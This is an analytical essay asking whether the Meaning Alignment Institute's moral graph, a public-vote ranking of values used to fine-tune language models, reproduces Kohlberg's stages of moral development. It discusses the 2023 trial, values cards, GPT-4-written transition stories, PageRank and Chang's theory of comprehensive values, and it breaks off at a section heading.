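# Do "which value is wiser?" judgments recreate a ladder of moral stages?

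## What is a moral graph, and what is a theory of moral stages?

A moral graph is a network of short descriptions of values, joined by arrows. Each arrow points from one value to another that members of the public judged wiser in a certain kind of situation. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, designed the moral graph to guide the training of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and tried it with 500 Americans in 2023.

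In psychology, a theory of moral stages holds that moral reasoning develops through a fixed order of stages, each more adequate than the one before. The best-known is the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's. Theories of this kind long dominated the study of moral development, as Lapsley and Narvaez note in *Moral Psychology at the Crossroads*.

A moral graph and a theory of moral stages both rank moral outlooks from worse to better. Kohlberg based his ranking on interviews and philosophical argument, while the Institute builds its ranking by asking people which value is wiser. The question is whether the ranking the Institute assembles from the public's answers matches the order of Kohlberg's stages.

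### A public source of values

Developers train a language model on a huge quantity of text and then train it further to shape how it answers, which requires some standard of a good answer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticize the usual standards in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. Often a small group of paid workers compares pairs of answers, and outsiders can't tell which values lie behind their choices. Another method gives the model a short list of written principles, which it has to interpret for itself. One public consultation on such a list produced the principle "The AI should always do the right thing", which leaves a lot open to interpretation.

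The Institute wants to collect values from the public in enough detail that anyone can check a model's answer against them. Its reason is partly political. Its earlier post *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* argues that millions of people will not accept a model that sometimes pushes back on their requests unless they can see how they contributed to the idea of wisdom it uses.

Klingefjord and colleagues use a moral graph instead of a poll because, they argue, values depend on circumstances and people's values improve as they learn what matters to them. Averaging people's values would lose that learning and produce "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". The graph is designed to record which way people think values improve, which a poll does not do.

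### The values card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values narrowly, as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You check that it is open, and you look for somewhere that allows a bit of intimacy. Both criteria guide your choice, but only the second counts as a value, because it concerns something you cherish.

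Slogans do not count as values, and a single word such as "honesty" is too vague because two people who prize honesty may pay attention to different things. The Institute therefore has a GPT-4 chatbot interview each participant about choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time. The chatbot then writes a values card with a title, a summary and a list of attentional policies, the things the person pays attention to when choosing by that value.

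One participant in the 2023 trial took up the question of how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The participant's first reply was that she should not do it, that life is sacred to God and that it would be murder. The chatbot asked for personal experience. It emerged that the participant had once suspected a pregnancy while at college, would have had an abortion, and had since "matured in my faith" and come to rely on the Bible for guidance. The chatbot offered this card:

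| Part of the card | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Religious Adherence |
| Summary | ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs. |
| Attentional policy | SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions |
| Attentional policy | FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles |
| Attentional policy | ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs |
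| Attentional policy | CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs |

The participant agreed, but only for fellow Christians, saying that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist keep to their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that each individual's beliefs deserve respect, and the transcript shows no change to the card. A values card is thus already a translation of what a participant says, and here "my religion is the true one" became something closer to "help each user follow their own religion".

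### The question about wisdom

A model needs information about when to use each value as well as the values themselves, so each comparison belongs to a moral context. This is a short phrase naming the aspect of a situation in which a value applies, such as "when advising someone in distress". A language model derives these phrases from the user's question.

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" in practical terms, within a given context. A person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B. That might be because A made clear what was really important about B, or because A balances B with other things that matter.

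Few people could apply this definition unaided, so participants read a transition story, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. GPT-4 writes the story, which is meant to make the move look like a plausible gain. In one example, the context is "when motivation is an issue". The narrator used to believe in discipline, pushed through routines and ended up exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity is a more enjoyable and lasting way to grow. Participants see the story beside the two cards, "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", and answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person became wiser.

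When enough participants agree on the direction, the Institute draws an arrow, or edge, and an algorithm later turns the edges into a ranking for each context. The 2023 trial produced 85 distinct values and 100 edges. Some pairs stayed unranked. For example, participants judged neither igniting curiosity nor fostering a healthy family environment to be wiser, since each matters in its own way.

### Development by reorganisation

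Kohlberg took his idea of a stage from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children think about rules and blame. In one of Piaget's examples, a boy breaks 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another boy breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children think the boy who broke 15 cups did worse, because they judge by the damage. From about age 10 or 11, children judge by the intention (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). At around the same age, they stop treating rules as sacred and begin to see them as arrangements people can change by agreement.

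Piaget saw this as a change in how a child thinks, not just a gain in information. A child who comes to see rules as agreements understands every rule they already know differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes how such a change happens. People fit new experiences into their existing way of thinking, forcing them where necessary. As the experiences that fit badly accumulate, the old structure loosens and people patch it with makeshift ideas. Eventually a more unified structure forms that can handle what the old one could not, and the cycle starts again.

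### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg began in the 1950s by interviewing 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer, and a druggist in the town has discovered a drug that might save her. The ingredients cost the druggist $200, and he charges $2,000. Heinz can borrow only about half the price, and the druggist won't sell the drug for less or let him pay later. So Heinz breaks into the shop and steals it. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

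Kohlberg scored the reasons a boy gave and cared little whether the answer was yes or no. He sorted the reasons into six stages on three levels. The answers below for stages 1 to 5 follow examples that Crain collected from the work of Kohlberg and his colleagues.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A sample answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad "because you'll get punished". |
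| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair deals | He should steal for his wife "because she might return the favor some day". |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good person, as family and community understand it | "He was a good man for wanting to save her." |
| Conventional | 4 | Keeping laws and duties so that society holds together | His motives were good, but if everyone with a good motive broke the law there would be chaos. |
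| Postconventional | 5 | Respecting the rights and fair procedures that any good society needs | "Life is more important than property." |
| Postconventional | 6 | Following impartial principles that every party could accept | Even the druggist, if he did not know whether he would be himself or the dying wife, would put her life first. |

The stage 6 answer is Kohlberg's reconstruction of how someone at that stage would reason. He and other researchers found nobody who reasoned that way consistently, and he stopped scoring the stage.

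People at different stages can give the same verdict. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both say that stealing is against the law, but the adult can explain what laws do for a society, while the child can only add that thieves go to jail. People at stages 4 and 5 may both speak of a right to life, but the person at stage 4 may base it on the Bible or the views of their group, while the person at stage 5 tries to work out what any society ought to value.

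Crain uses an imagined conversation to show how someone might move from one stage to the next. A man says that everyone should obey a new law because laws hold society together, and a woman points out that Nazi Germany was well organised too. The man sees the flaw in his view and perhaps moves a little towards stage 5. The Institute's transition stories follow the same pattern, in which a person holds an outlook, runs into its limits and comes away with a better one.

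### Three claims that people run together

"Kohlberg's theory" is often shorthand for three separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

The claim about *sequence*, that people pass through the stages in order, is a factual one that researchers can test by interviewing the same people repeatedly. The early results did not fit it well, because some teenagers seemed to skip a stage and others to slip back. Kohlberg and his colleagues then rewrote the scoring method, working from seven boys in the original sample, and applied it to 51 others from that sample whom they had followed for 20 years. This time nobody skipped a stage, and about 6 percent showed signs of slipping back. Crain reports that four other studies found much the same, though two of them found somewhat more slipping back, up to 15 percent. This is decent support for the claim, but it would be stronger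 if the original scoring method had produced it.

The claim about *adequacy* is that later stages are better. Kohlberg argued that each stage keeps the insights of the one before and repairs a gap in it. The order in which stages appear doesn't show that later ones are better, since cynicism, for example, can develop late in life without being an improvement. The evidence for the sequence also doesn't depend on the claim about adequacy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist James Rest and his colleagues presented twenty years of findings without Kohlberg's bolder philosophical claims, and the sequence still held.

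A still stronger claim, about *judges*, is that people who reason at later stages judge better, so their verdicts deserve more weight. Kohlberg's interview measures how people reason, and two people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts on the Heinz dilemma. Good reasoning also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Crain cites a review of 75 studies by the psychologist Augusto Blasi, who found an overall link between moral reasoning and action but thought other variables were needed to explain it.

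The moral graph relies on the claim that some values are wiser than others in a given context, which is similar to the adequacy claim. It does not require everyone to pass through the values in the same order, although Klingefjord and colleagues compare it to a map of moral learning. It also gives no participant extra votes. The Institute comes closest to the claim about judges in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which suggests that one person's judgment can extend another's. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser still, then Alice can count as backing Carla's, because Alice has already said that Betty is wise about this. Betty is trusted on one narrow matter because of her value there, rather than her schooling or a test score.

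### The suspicion, stated exactly

When enough people judge which of two values is wiser, values that express conventional reasoning may end up below values that express postconventional reasoning. If this happened across contexts, the graph would amount to a stage ladder, which is a single ranking of values in the order of a stage theory.

Klingefjord and colleagues build on Taylor and another philosopher, Ruth Chang, and do not cite Kohlberg. Their graph could still rank values in the order of his stages, even if nobody mentions stages and every participant is treated as an equal. Similarly, if people sort books by comparing two at a time and putting the more impressive one higher, and they find thick books impressive, the books end up in order of page count even though nobody has counted pages.

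The "Religious Adherence" card gives a reason to take the suspicion seriously. In the 2023 graph it belongs to a branch about religion whose top value is "Faith-anchored personal growth", which directs ChatGPT towards the user's own relationship with their faith and conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a move away from ideology, but a reader of Kohlberg might see it as a climb from stage 4 towards the postconventional level. In the interview the participant had quoted a commandment, and a summary titled *Stages of Moral Development According to Kohlberg* contrasts stage 6 principles with concrete rules, using the Ten Commandments as its example.

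But that is only one branch, and the move from discipline to curiosity is hard to place on Kohlberg's scale at all. Even "Religious Adherence" could fit several stages. Attention to the consequences of not adhering could be stage 1, feelings of loyalty suggest stage 3, and deference to a religious group's teaching suggests stage 4. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, but a values card lists what someone attends to and may leave out why it matters to them.

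A fair test would have several trained coders, without seeing the votes, assign each card to a stage where they can. It would then count how many of the edges between cards at different stages point to the higher stage. If 50 of the trial's 100 edges joined cards at different stages, chance alone would send between 18 and 32 of them upward about 97 percent of the time. This range is probably too narrow, because it treats the edges as independent and many share a card. Forty upward edges would still be a clear sign that the judgments favor higher stages, but 28 could easily be chance.

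The suspicion is true if upward edges clearly outnumber downward ones in most contexts, and still do when pairs containing a comprehensive value are excluded. A comprehensive value is one that covers the concerns of two or more others and specifies how to balance them. The suspicion is partly true if the pattern appears only in some contexts, such as those about religion or authority, or if it disappears once comprehensive values are excluded. In the latter case, the graph would resemble a stage ladder only because both rank balanced values higher. The suspicion is false if edges run downward about as often as upward. It would also fail, though less satisfyingly, if the coders could not agree on a stage for most of the cards, because there would then be no stage order to compare the edges with.

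A positive result would not show where the order came from, since either the participants' own judgement or the stories GPT-4 wrote for them could produce it. It also would not show whether the order disadvantaged any group of participants.

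## How do votes about wisdom become a ranking of values?

In the 2023 trial, each participant worked out a card with the chatbot and judged three short stories. An algorithm then assembled the ranking of the 85 values from those judgments; no participant ranked the values. The Institute calls the whole procedure Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). Whether it could produce a stage ladder depends partly on who or what determines, at each step, which value might go above which.

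The researchers chose three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, all meant to be divisive: the Christian girl's question about abortion, a parent's question about how to make a 10-year-old do his homework instead of sitting at the computer, and a question about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. Each participant picked one question to work on. The 500 participants came through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, with quotas for age, sex and political affiliation but not for education. Half of them finished within 15 minutes.

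### From an interview to a shared card

The chatbot has four ways of getting from an opinion to a value. It can ask what the person attends to in similar choices, what good thing a rule is meant to protect, when in their own life they lived by the value, or whom they admire for it and what that person would notice. Before it writes a card, it checks that the items matter to the person in themselves, not just as means to something else. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants ended up with a card. The interview doesn't rank the values, but it determines which ones will be compared.

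Before showing the participant a new card, the software looks for existing cards with similar attentional policies, ignoring the titles, and a language model judges whether any of them is the same value. The test is strict in principle, since two cards match only if people following them would notice exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant instead sees the older card, which the chatbot wrote for somebody else, and says how well it fits. If there isn't, the new card joins the pool. About 485 people shared 85 cards, or nearly six people to a card, and 95 percent felt that the shared version represented them well.

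Merging cards affects the ranking because arrows attach to cards, not people, though merging doesn't choose an arrow's direction either. Suppose one participant's card is about listening to parents, another's is about listening to a pastor, and the model merges them into "seeking guidance from elders". Any value that people later judge wiser than taking a parent's advice will then also rank above taking a pastor's, even if no one would have agreed to that.

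### Who chooses the direction

Participants next looked at six cards and marked those that would be wise to apply to their question. These are votes for a card and don't create arrows. People chose cards from a different question about as often as cards from their own (38.3 against 38.2 percent), so the cards seem to apply beyond the question that prompted them.

The arrows come from the transition stories. The language model groups cards that could plausibly be wiser and less wise versions of each other, so participants never vote on pairs it doesn't group. It also sets the direction of each story, from one card to the other. The software shows each participant the three stories closest in theme to their own card.

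Participants confirm or reject a direction that the model has proposed. As Klingefjord and colleagues describe it, a majority of "yes" answers draws the arrow, and a "no" only leaves it undrawn. The arrow can run the other way only if the model writes a second story in which someone makes the opposite move. For example, one card might be about obeying the law and another about following one's conscience. If GPT-4 writes only the story that goes from law to conscience, participants can rank conscience higher or leave the pair unranked, but they can't rank law higher.

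The direction of the stories affects what the proposed count of upward and downward edges can show. Forty upward edges out of 50 would be much weaker evidence of a preference for higher stages if 45 of the 50 stories had pointed upward to begin with. Klingefjord and colleagues do not say how many pairs had a story in each direction.

### What participants are supposed to be judging

Under the Institute's definition, a wiser value removes your need for the old one. In the astronomy story, curiosity replaces discipline because it brings the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to provide. A value can also replace an old one by balancing it against something else. Someone who was once honest whatever the consequences, and has since learned when honesty should give way to tact, no longer needs the old rule because the new one covers it.

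The definition compares a value only with the one it replaces, and it does not depend on any final moral principle, such as maximizing happiness or obeying a universal law. That makes agreement easier, since a Christian and an atheist might accept the same small step without agreeing on where morality comes from. It also means that the definition contains no ladder, so any long ranking has to come from joining the steps together.

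This definition describes what someone finds out by living with both values, but participants judge a fictional character after reading one paragraph. Edelman and Klingefjord (2023), in *OpenAI x DFT*, the Institute's first report on the trial, treat the answers as a proxy for whether one value is more comprehensive than the other, which they distinguish from being more general. Klingefjord and colleagues say the stories make participants more likely to use "wiser" in the intended sense, but concede that the stories can't guarantee it. A "yes" counts toward the same arrow whether a participant gives it because the character ends up happier or after thinking about what the new value covers.

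### When answers become an edge

The 2023 report and the 2024 paper cover the same trial but describe this step differently.

| | Edelman and Klingefjord (2023) | Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Wiser, less wise, unrelated or parallel, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Rule for an edge | Most voters agree, no substantial minority thinks the opposite, and answers vary little | A majority agrees |
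| Number of edges | 71 candidates with enough votes, of which 2 fell to disagreement about direction | 100 edges |
| Conflicts left out | 2 of 71, or just under 3 percent | About 4 percent |
| Loops | No edge where there would be a loop | One small cycle, whose edges the ranking ignored |

The answer options matter because a plain "no" could mean either that the character became less wise or that the two values are unrelated. The four options in the report distinguish these meanings and let participants say that a story puts the values in the wrong order. The report also calls the two rejected edges "bidirectional", which suggests that some pairs received votes in both directions.

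The edge counts don't match either. If 71 pairs had enough votes and 2 of them failed, at most 69 edges remain, so the paper's 100 must include some that aren't in the report. The researchers may have gathered more votes after the report, accepted pairs with fewer votes, or counted one pair several times in different contexts.

Each edge received so few votes that the choice of threshold matters. Five hundred people judging three stories each gives at most 1,500 answers, an average of 15 for each of the 100 edges, and fewer if some answers went to rejected pairs. If 8 of 15 people say that the character became wiser and 7 say the opposite, the edge would be included under a simple majority but excluded under the report's rule. Neither document gives the exact cutoffs. Edelman and Klingefjord refer readers to the project's code, in a public repository that OpenAI (2023) set up for the ten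 teams it funded, and anyone trying to reproduce the edges would have to start there.

Edelman and Klingefjord present the 2 rejected edges out of 71 as a sign that people agree about wisdom far more than most of us expect. But people voted on pairs of values that a language model had already picked out as plausible improvements, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would agree about two values drawn at random.

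### From edges to a ranking

Klingefjord and colleagues turn the edges into a ranking with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. The algorithm models a reader who starts at a random card. At each step, the reader either follows an edge to a wiser card, with a probability called the damping factor (usually 0.85), or jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing edge, the reader always jumps. A card's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it.

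Take four values in one context. Some participants judge B wiser than A, others judge C wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than C. To work out the scores, give every card 1 point and add 0.85 of the score of the card below it:

- A = 1
- B = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85
- C = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57
- D = 1 + 0.85 × 2.57 ≈ 3.19

A, B, C and D get about 12, 21, 30 and 37 percent of the total score. D ranks first, although nobody compared it with A or B. If the Institute had counted the arrows pointing at each card, B, C and D would have tied with one each.

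Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. You could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone to name the best person they know and then follow the referrals. The second method uses what people know about those near them, and it can lead to someone most people have never heard of.

It also means that a modest lean in the votes can become larger in the ranking. Suppose that every arrow joins neighboring stages, that 65 percent of arrows point to the higher one, and that the arrows are independent. Following three arrows in a row will then lead to a stage above the starting one about 72 percent of the time, and following five will do so about 76 percent of the time. So the top of a ranking could look more like the top of Kohlberg's scale than you would expect from the individual judgments.

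Whoever runs the procedure chooses how much the long chains count. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* proposed an adjustable setting for how far up the "wisdom gradient" to go, with the aim of producing a model wiser than the one most users would vote for themselves. PageRank's damping factor has a similar effect. At 0.5, the four shares become 16, 24, 29 and 31 percent, and D's lead over C almost disappears. Klingefjord and colleagues do not state which damping factor they used.

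### What the transitivity assumption adds

Following arrows in this way assumes that wisdom is transitive, meaning that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. The definition makes this reasonable for one person in one context. If you don't need A once you have B, and don't need B once you have C, you shouldn't need A once you have C.

The graph, however, combines the votes of different people, and majority votes can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority votes form a cycle.

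The reason for each step can also change from one step to the next. In the astronomy story, curiosity replaces discipline because both are supposed to serve a sense of achievement. Suppose a second story replaces curiosity with patient listening, on the grounds that both help you understand other people. Each step might be a fair gain in wisdom, but the parent who began with discipline wanted a child who gets things done, and patient listening may do little for that. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move to a different underlying good a "shift in focus". They design the stories to avoid such shifts within a single step, but nobody checks for shifts over several steps.

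They offer two pieces of evidence that the assumption holds. The first is that the trial produced only one small cycle. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a cycle can form only where edges close a loop, and the graph may have few loops. It takes 84 edges to join 85 cards into one network without any loops, so if the graph is one network, the other 16 edges add only 16 independent loops. If coin flips had decided the direction of every arrow, a loop of three cards would have been a cycle one time in four, and a loop of four cards one time in eight. Chance alone might therefore have produced only a few cycles. If many of the 85 cards were not connected to the rest, the graph would have more loops, and finding only one cycle would be better evidence.

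The other evidence is that most participants accepted the card that others had placed directly above their own. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step, and they ask for more research. In the four-value example, this is like asking someone who holds A about B, but the ranking requires that person to accept D as well.

### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

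Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know whether the values of people with relevant experience would be recognized without anyone naming those people as experts in advance. For the abortion question, they used a language model to search the interviews and found 60 in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These interviews produced 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the interviews (22 percent).

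As the researchers added edges from more participants, this card rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. They take this as some evidence that the procedure brings out expertise. But this is only one card in one scenario, and other factors could have raised its rank, including the choice of pairs and the direction of the stories. A better test would follow all 20 values and compare them with values from people who had no such experience.

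The two counts moved in opposite directions, which matters for the stage question. The title "Informed Autonomy" sounds postconventional in Kohlberg's terms, but a coder would need to see the reasons behind it to assign a stage. If the card is postconventional, the method of combining the answers would have moved the ranking towards a ladder of stages, while the direct votes did not.

### Where the order stops

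The Institute looks for winners separately in each context, so winning "when motivation is an issue" doesn't raise a value's rank when someone is in distress. Separating contexts also keeps chains of values short. Klingefjord and colleagues show winning values for two contexts in each of the three scenarios. If those are six different contexts, the 100 edges average fewer than 17 per context. Eighty-five values can form 3,570 pairs, so the edges cover less than 3 percent of them. A single ladder covering all of moral life would need far more connections.

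Separate branches are another limit, though PageRank partly hides them. It scores even cards that participants left unranked against each other, such as the ones about igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. If the two scores differ, one card ranks above the other even though nobody judged it wiser. The difference comes from what lies below each card.

Branching can even reverse the participants' judgments. Suppose they judge B wiser than A, and then judge both D and E wiser than B. A card with two outgoing arrows splits the score it passes on equally between them. B scores 1.85 as before, but D and E each get only 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ÷ 2, or about 1.79. B therefore ranks first, even though participants judged D and E wiser. This follows from the standard form of PageRank, and a version that gave more weight to some edges could behave differently. In either case, the edges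 are the better guide to what people judged, because the ranking could make a stage order look weaker or stronger than it is in the edges.

### Whether a larger graph exists

Edelman and Klingefjord planned a graph with participants from around the world and 100 cases instead of 3, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it.

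The follow-up work seems to have relied less on the public. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data from the theory of moral learning, train an open model on it and pay workers to evaluate the result. The funding site lists the project as complete, but its final report contains no results, only a statement that the money came from other sources. A Meaning Alignment Institute project page describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress.

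Even a synthetic graph much larger than the first one could leave the present question open, because it would record which values a language model ranks higher rather than which ones people judge wiser. It is unclear whether the Institute ever finished a larger graph built from people's votes. MGE's evidence about the public's judgments still comes from the trial of 500 Americans.

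## Do the criteria for a wiser value match those for a higher stage?

Votes about wisdom could follow the order of Kohlberg's stages because the Institute may be asking participants to look for what Kohlberg looked for. He considered a stage of reasoning higher if it was more differentiated, integrated and reversible. The Institute calls a value wiser if it clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with other things that matter. If the two sets of criteria were equivalent, even participants who understood the question perfectly would recreate his ladder of stages.

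### What makes a stage higher

Reasoning is more differentiated when it separates considerations that simpler reasoning treats as one. To someone at stage 4, "Heinz broke the law" and "Heinz did wrong" mean nearly the same thing, while someone at stage 5 can agree that he broke the law and still ask whether he did wrong.

Reasoning is more integrated when it brings separate considerations into one way of deciding. *A New "Stairway to Moral Heaven"?* (Minnameier, 2000) gives the example of children who want the same toy and learn to take turns, so that each gets an equal share. Then one child gets a new toy, and friends come round to play. Equal turns no longer look quite fair, because the owner can play with the toy whenever he likes, while his friends have only the afternoon. If he lets them have it for the afternoon, he has combined the idea of equal shares with a sense of what each person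 already has.

In Minnameier's version of the theory, each stage has a problem that only the next stage can solve. He needs 27 stages to work out this pattern, and he argues that Kohlberg's own stages lack the precision Kohlberg demanded of a stage theory. So people can accept the criteria and still disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins.

A judgment is reversible if you could still accept it after changing places with anyone it affects. The stage 6 answer to the Heinz dilemma passes this test because even the druggist could accept it. But imagining yourself in the other person's place is not enough by itself. If two children want the same toy, each wants to have it himself, but when he imagines being the other child, he wants that child to have it. They need a rule, such as taking turns, that both can accept from either side.

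Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, trace Kohlberg's approach to Kant. Kohlberg gave priority to justice, meaning fair procedures for balancing conflicting claims, because he thought all rational people could agree on those procedures. He set aside ideas of the good life because people disagree about them. A values card records what someone cherishes, which is closer to an idea of the good life than to justice in Kohlberg's sense.

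### Where the lists meet

| Kohlberg's criterion | Closest part of the Institute's definition | Match |
|---|---|---|
| More differentiated | The new value clarifies what was really important about the old one | Partial |
| More integrated | The new value balances the old one with other important values | Close |
| More reversible | None | None |

Balancing is close to integration. Someone who has learned when honesty should give way to tact has one value that covers both concerns and determines which comes first in a given situation. Kohlberg would want to know the person's reasons before assigning a stage, but this is the sort of change he had in mind.

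Clarifying a value only sometimes involves differentiation. A parent who prizes obedience may realize that their aim all along was the child's safety. They have then separated obedience from safety, which they used to treat as one thing, as Kohlberg's criterion requires. But a man who collects expensive wine may also realize that he really enjoys drinking it with friends. This clarifies his old value but has nothing to do with a stage of moral reasoning.

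Reversibility has no counterpart in the Institute's definition because that definition concerns only the person who changes values. A negotiator who used to care most about winning might learn to balance it with a love of elegant deals. If she no longer needs her old value, she has become wiser by that definition, even if she has never considered how her deals look to the other side. In that case, her reasoning may still be at stage 2.

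The votes might make up for this if people on different sides had to agree. Edelman and Klingefjord report many cases where a Republican and a Democrat chose different values and then both judged a third value wiser than their own, but they did not give these edges extra weight. Agreement between political parties is also different from agreement between the people affected. For example, no 10-year-olds voted on the homework question, which affects a 10-year-old boy.

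The interview introduces some reversibility before anyone votes. The participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card wanted religious support only for fellow Christians, but the chatbot worded the card to support each user's own religion, which people of many faiths could accept.

### Chang's "more comprehensive value"

The balancing part of the definition comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, whose standard is stricter than taking more things into account. In *All Things Considered* (2004), Chang asks what makes it true that one option is better than another "all things considered". Suppose a department is choosing between two philosophers, one more original and the other more knowledgeable about the history of the subject, and rightly judges the more original one better. Chang argues that originality gets its greater weight from a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which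 has both qualities as parts and determines how much each counts.

She reaches this answer partly by ruling out others. She rejects the idea that the values determine their own weights, as gravity and electromagnetism interact without a third force to govern them. Her reason is that the weights change with the circumstances. If you have $20, the low price of a grilled cheese sandwich counts for more against the healthiness of broccoli than if you have $50. If nothing explained the weights, there would have to be a separate brute fact for every amount of money you might have.

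A principle might also settle the weights, such as "other things equal, one ought to keep one's promises". But something has to determine when keeping a promise would mean sacrificing too much, and Chang argues that this again requires a more comprehensive value. That value often has no name. For example, two secretaries in 1950 could have agreed that one boss behaved worse than another, although nobody yet had the term "sexual harassment" for what they were comparing.

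A value can apply to many things and still give no help when two of them conflict. Chang calls "value" and "what one has most reason to do" category concepts, because they group things together without ranking them. The concept of color, for example, covers red and blue but gives no way to say which is better.

Chang also suggests testing whether a comprehensive value is real by asking whether you can be mistaken about the weights of its parts. Suppose you had to choose the best of a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, judging by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste. You wouldn't know how to weigh these criteria. You could declare that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but you would have made up a "Frankenstein" value, stitched together from parts that don't belong together. Chang admits that she cannot say what holds a real comprehensive value together,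 and compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle.

The Institute uses this theory for a different purpose. Chang wants to explain what makes a judgment correct, and allows in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that someone can reach the right judgment without having the comprehensive value in mind. A values card, however, has to list what a person pays attention to.

A more comprehensive value also isn't necessarily wiser. Beauty pageant judges weigh talent, community spirit, beauty and poise in a swimsuit, and Chang suggests that a dated notion of femininity may unify these criteria. That notion would be more comprehensive than talent, but few people would call someone wiser for coming to value it instead of talent.

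### More comprehensive or only more general?

*Stages of Moral Development According to Kohlberg* describes the principles of stage 6, the highest stage, as comprehensive, universal, consistent and abstract. Chang distinguishes comprehensiveness from abstractness. If participants favored abstract values when they meant to favor comprehensive ones, the moral graph would look more like a stage ladder than the Institute's definition requires.

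Edelman and Klingefjord deny that they are trying to draw arrows toward more "general" values. They argue that both cards in a story come from the same kind of interview, so both should be about equally detailed. But in the same post, they write that the chatbot usually finds "a relatable, more universal value" behind a participant's slogan or rule. They also describe asking what ChatGPT should take into account as slightly more abstract than asking how it should respond.

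These statements are compatible because the interview can make everyone's values more general, and the arrows can then connect cards that are about equally general. To test the denial properly, you would have to look at the cards and arrows separately.

Participants chose cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 against 38.2 percent). This is the best evidence about the cards, and Klingefjord and colleagues take it as a sign that the cards generalize to new situations.

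Another explanation is that the cards are abstract enough to suit almost any question. "Igniting Curiosity" came from the question about homework but does not mention children, homework or computers. "Religious Adherence" mentions neither abortion nor Christianity. If an interview removes the details of a question, the resulting card will seem relevant to other questions too.

How the software chose cards also makes the result hard to interpret. It took the 12 cards with the highest share of votes so far and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six closest in theme to their own card. A card from another question was therefore more likely to appear if it was already popular or resembled something the participant cared about, so 38.3 percent is not the rate at which people would accept a random card from another question.

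The two figures may also differ more than they appear to. If 500 people each saw six cards, they made about 3,000 choices, and chance could hide a real difference of three or four percentage points in a sample that size. However, participants passed over more than 60 percent of the cards, even after this favorable selection. They would probably have accepted more if the cards had been vague enough to suit everything.

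The cards are probably somewhat abstract, but that is little evidence about the arrows between them. If all the cards are equally abstract, participants can't be moving from less abstract ones to more abstract ones. The upgrades the Institute has described support its denial on this point. Curiosity is no more general than discipline, and finding someone a mentor is no more general than giving them a list of viewpoints.

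The trial's records could provide a better test. For each card, someone could calculate how often participants with a different question accepted it, as a rough measure of how general the card is. If the card at the head of an arrow scored higher than the card at its tail in far more than half the pairs, that would be strong evidence against the denial.

### What it means to be sensitive to context

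One form of sensitivity to context is noticing the details of a case, which Kohlberg's higher stages require. A child at stage 1 applies a fixed rule against stealing, while an adult at stage 5 asks what the druggist and Heinz's wife each stand to lose and whether Heinz had already tried to pay. A wiser value in the Institute's sense is similar when it involves putting honesty first in one situation and tact in another.

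But Kohlberg considered stage 5 more adequate than stage 4 in every context, whether people were reasoning about medicine, taxes or homework. The Institute, by contrast, allows a value to be wiser in one context and not in another.

Chang gives a reason to think a fixed ranking would fail. Normally, the more you must sacrifice to rescue a stranger, the weaker your duty to do it compared with your own interests. She then imagines a world that a meteor is about to destroy and in which nobody has ever gone beyond the call of duty. The important thing might then be that somebody does so at least once. In that case, a greater sacrifice would give the rescue more weight, even though the stranger and the two competing values have not changed.

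The Institute's contexts may restrict a ranking less than this suggests. One context, "when the user has a decision to make", covers a large share of the times someone would ask ChatGPT for advice. A value ranked wiser in a context that broad is close to being ranked wiser in general.

### What participants moved away from, and toward

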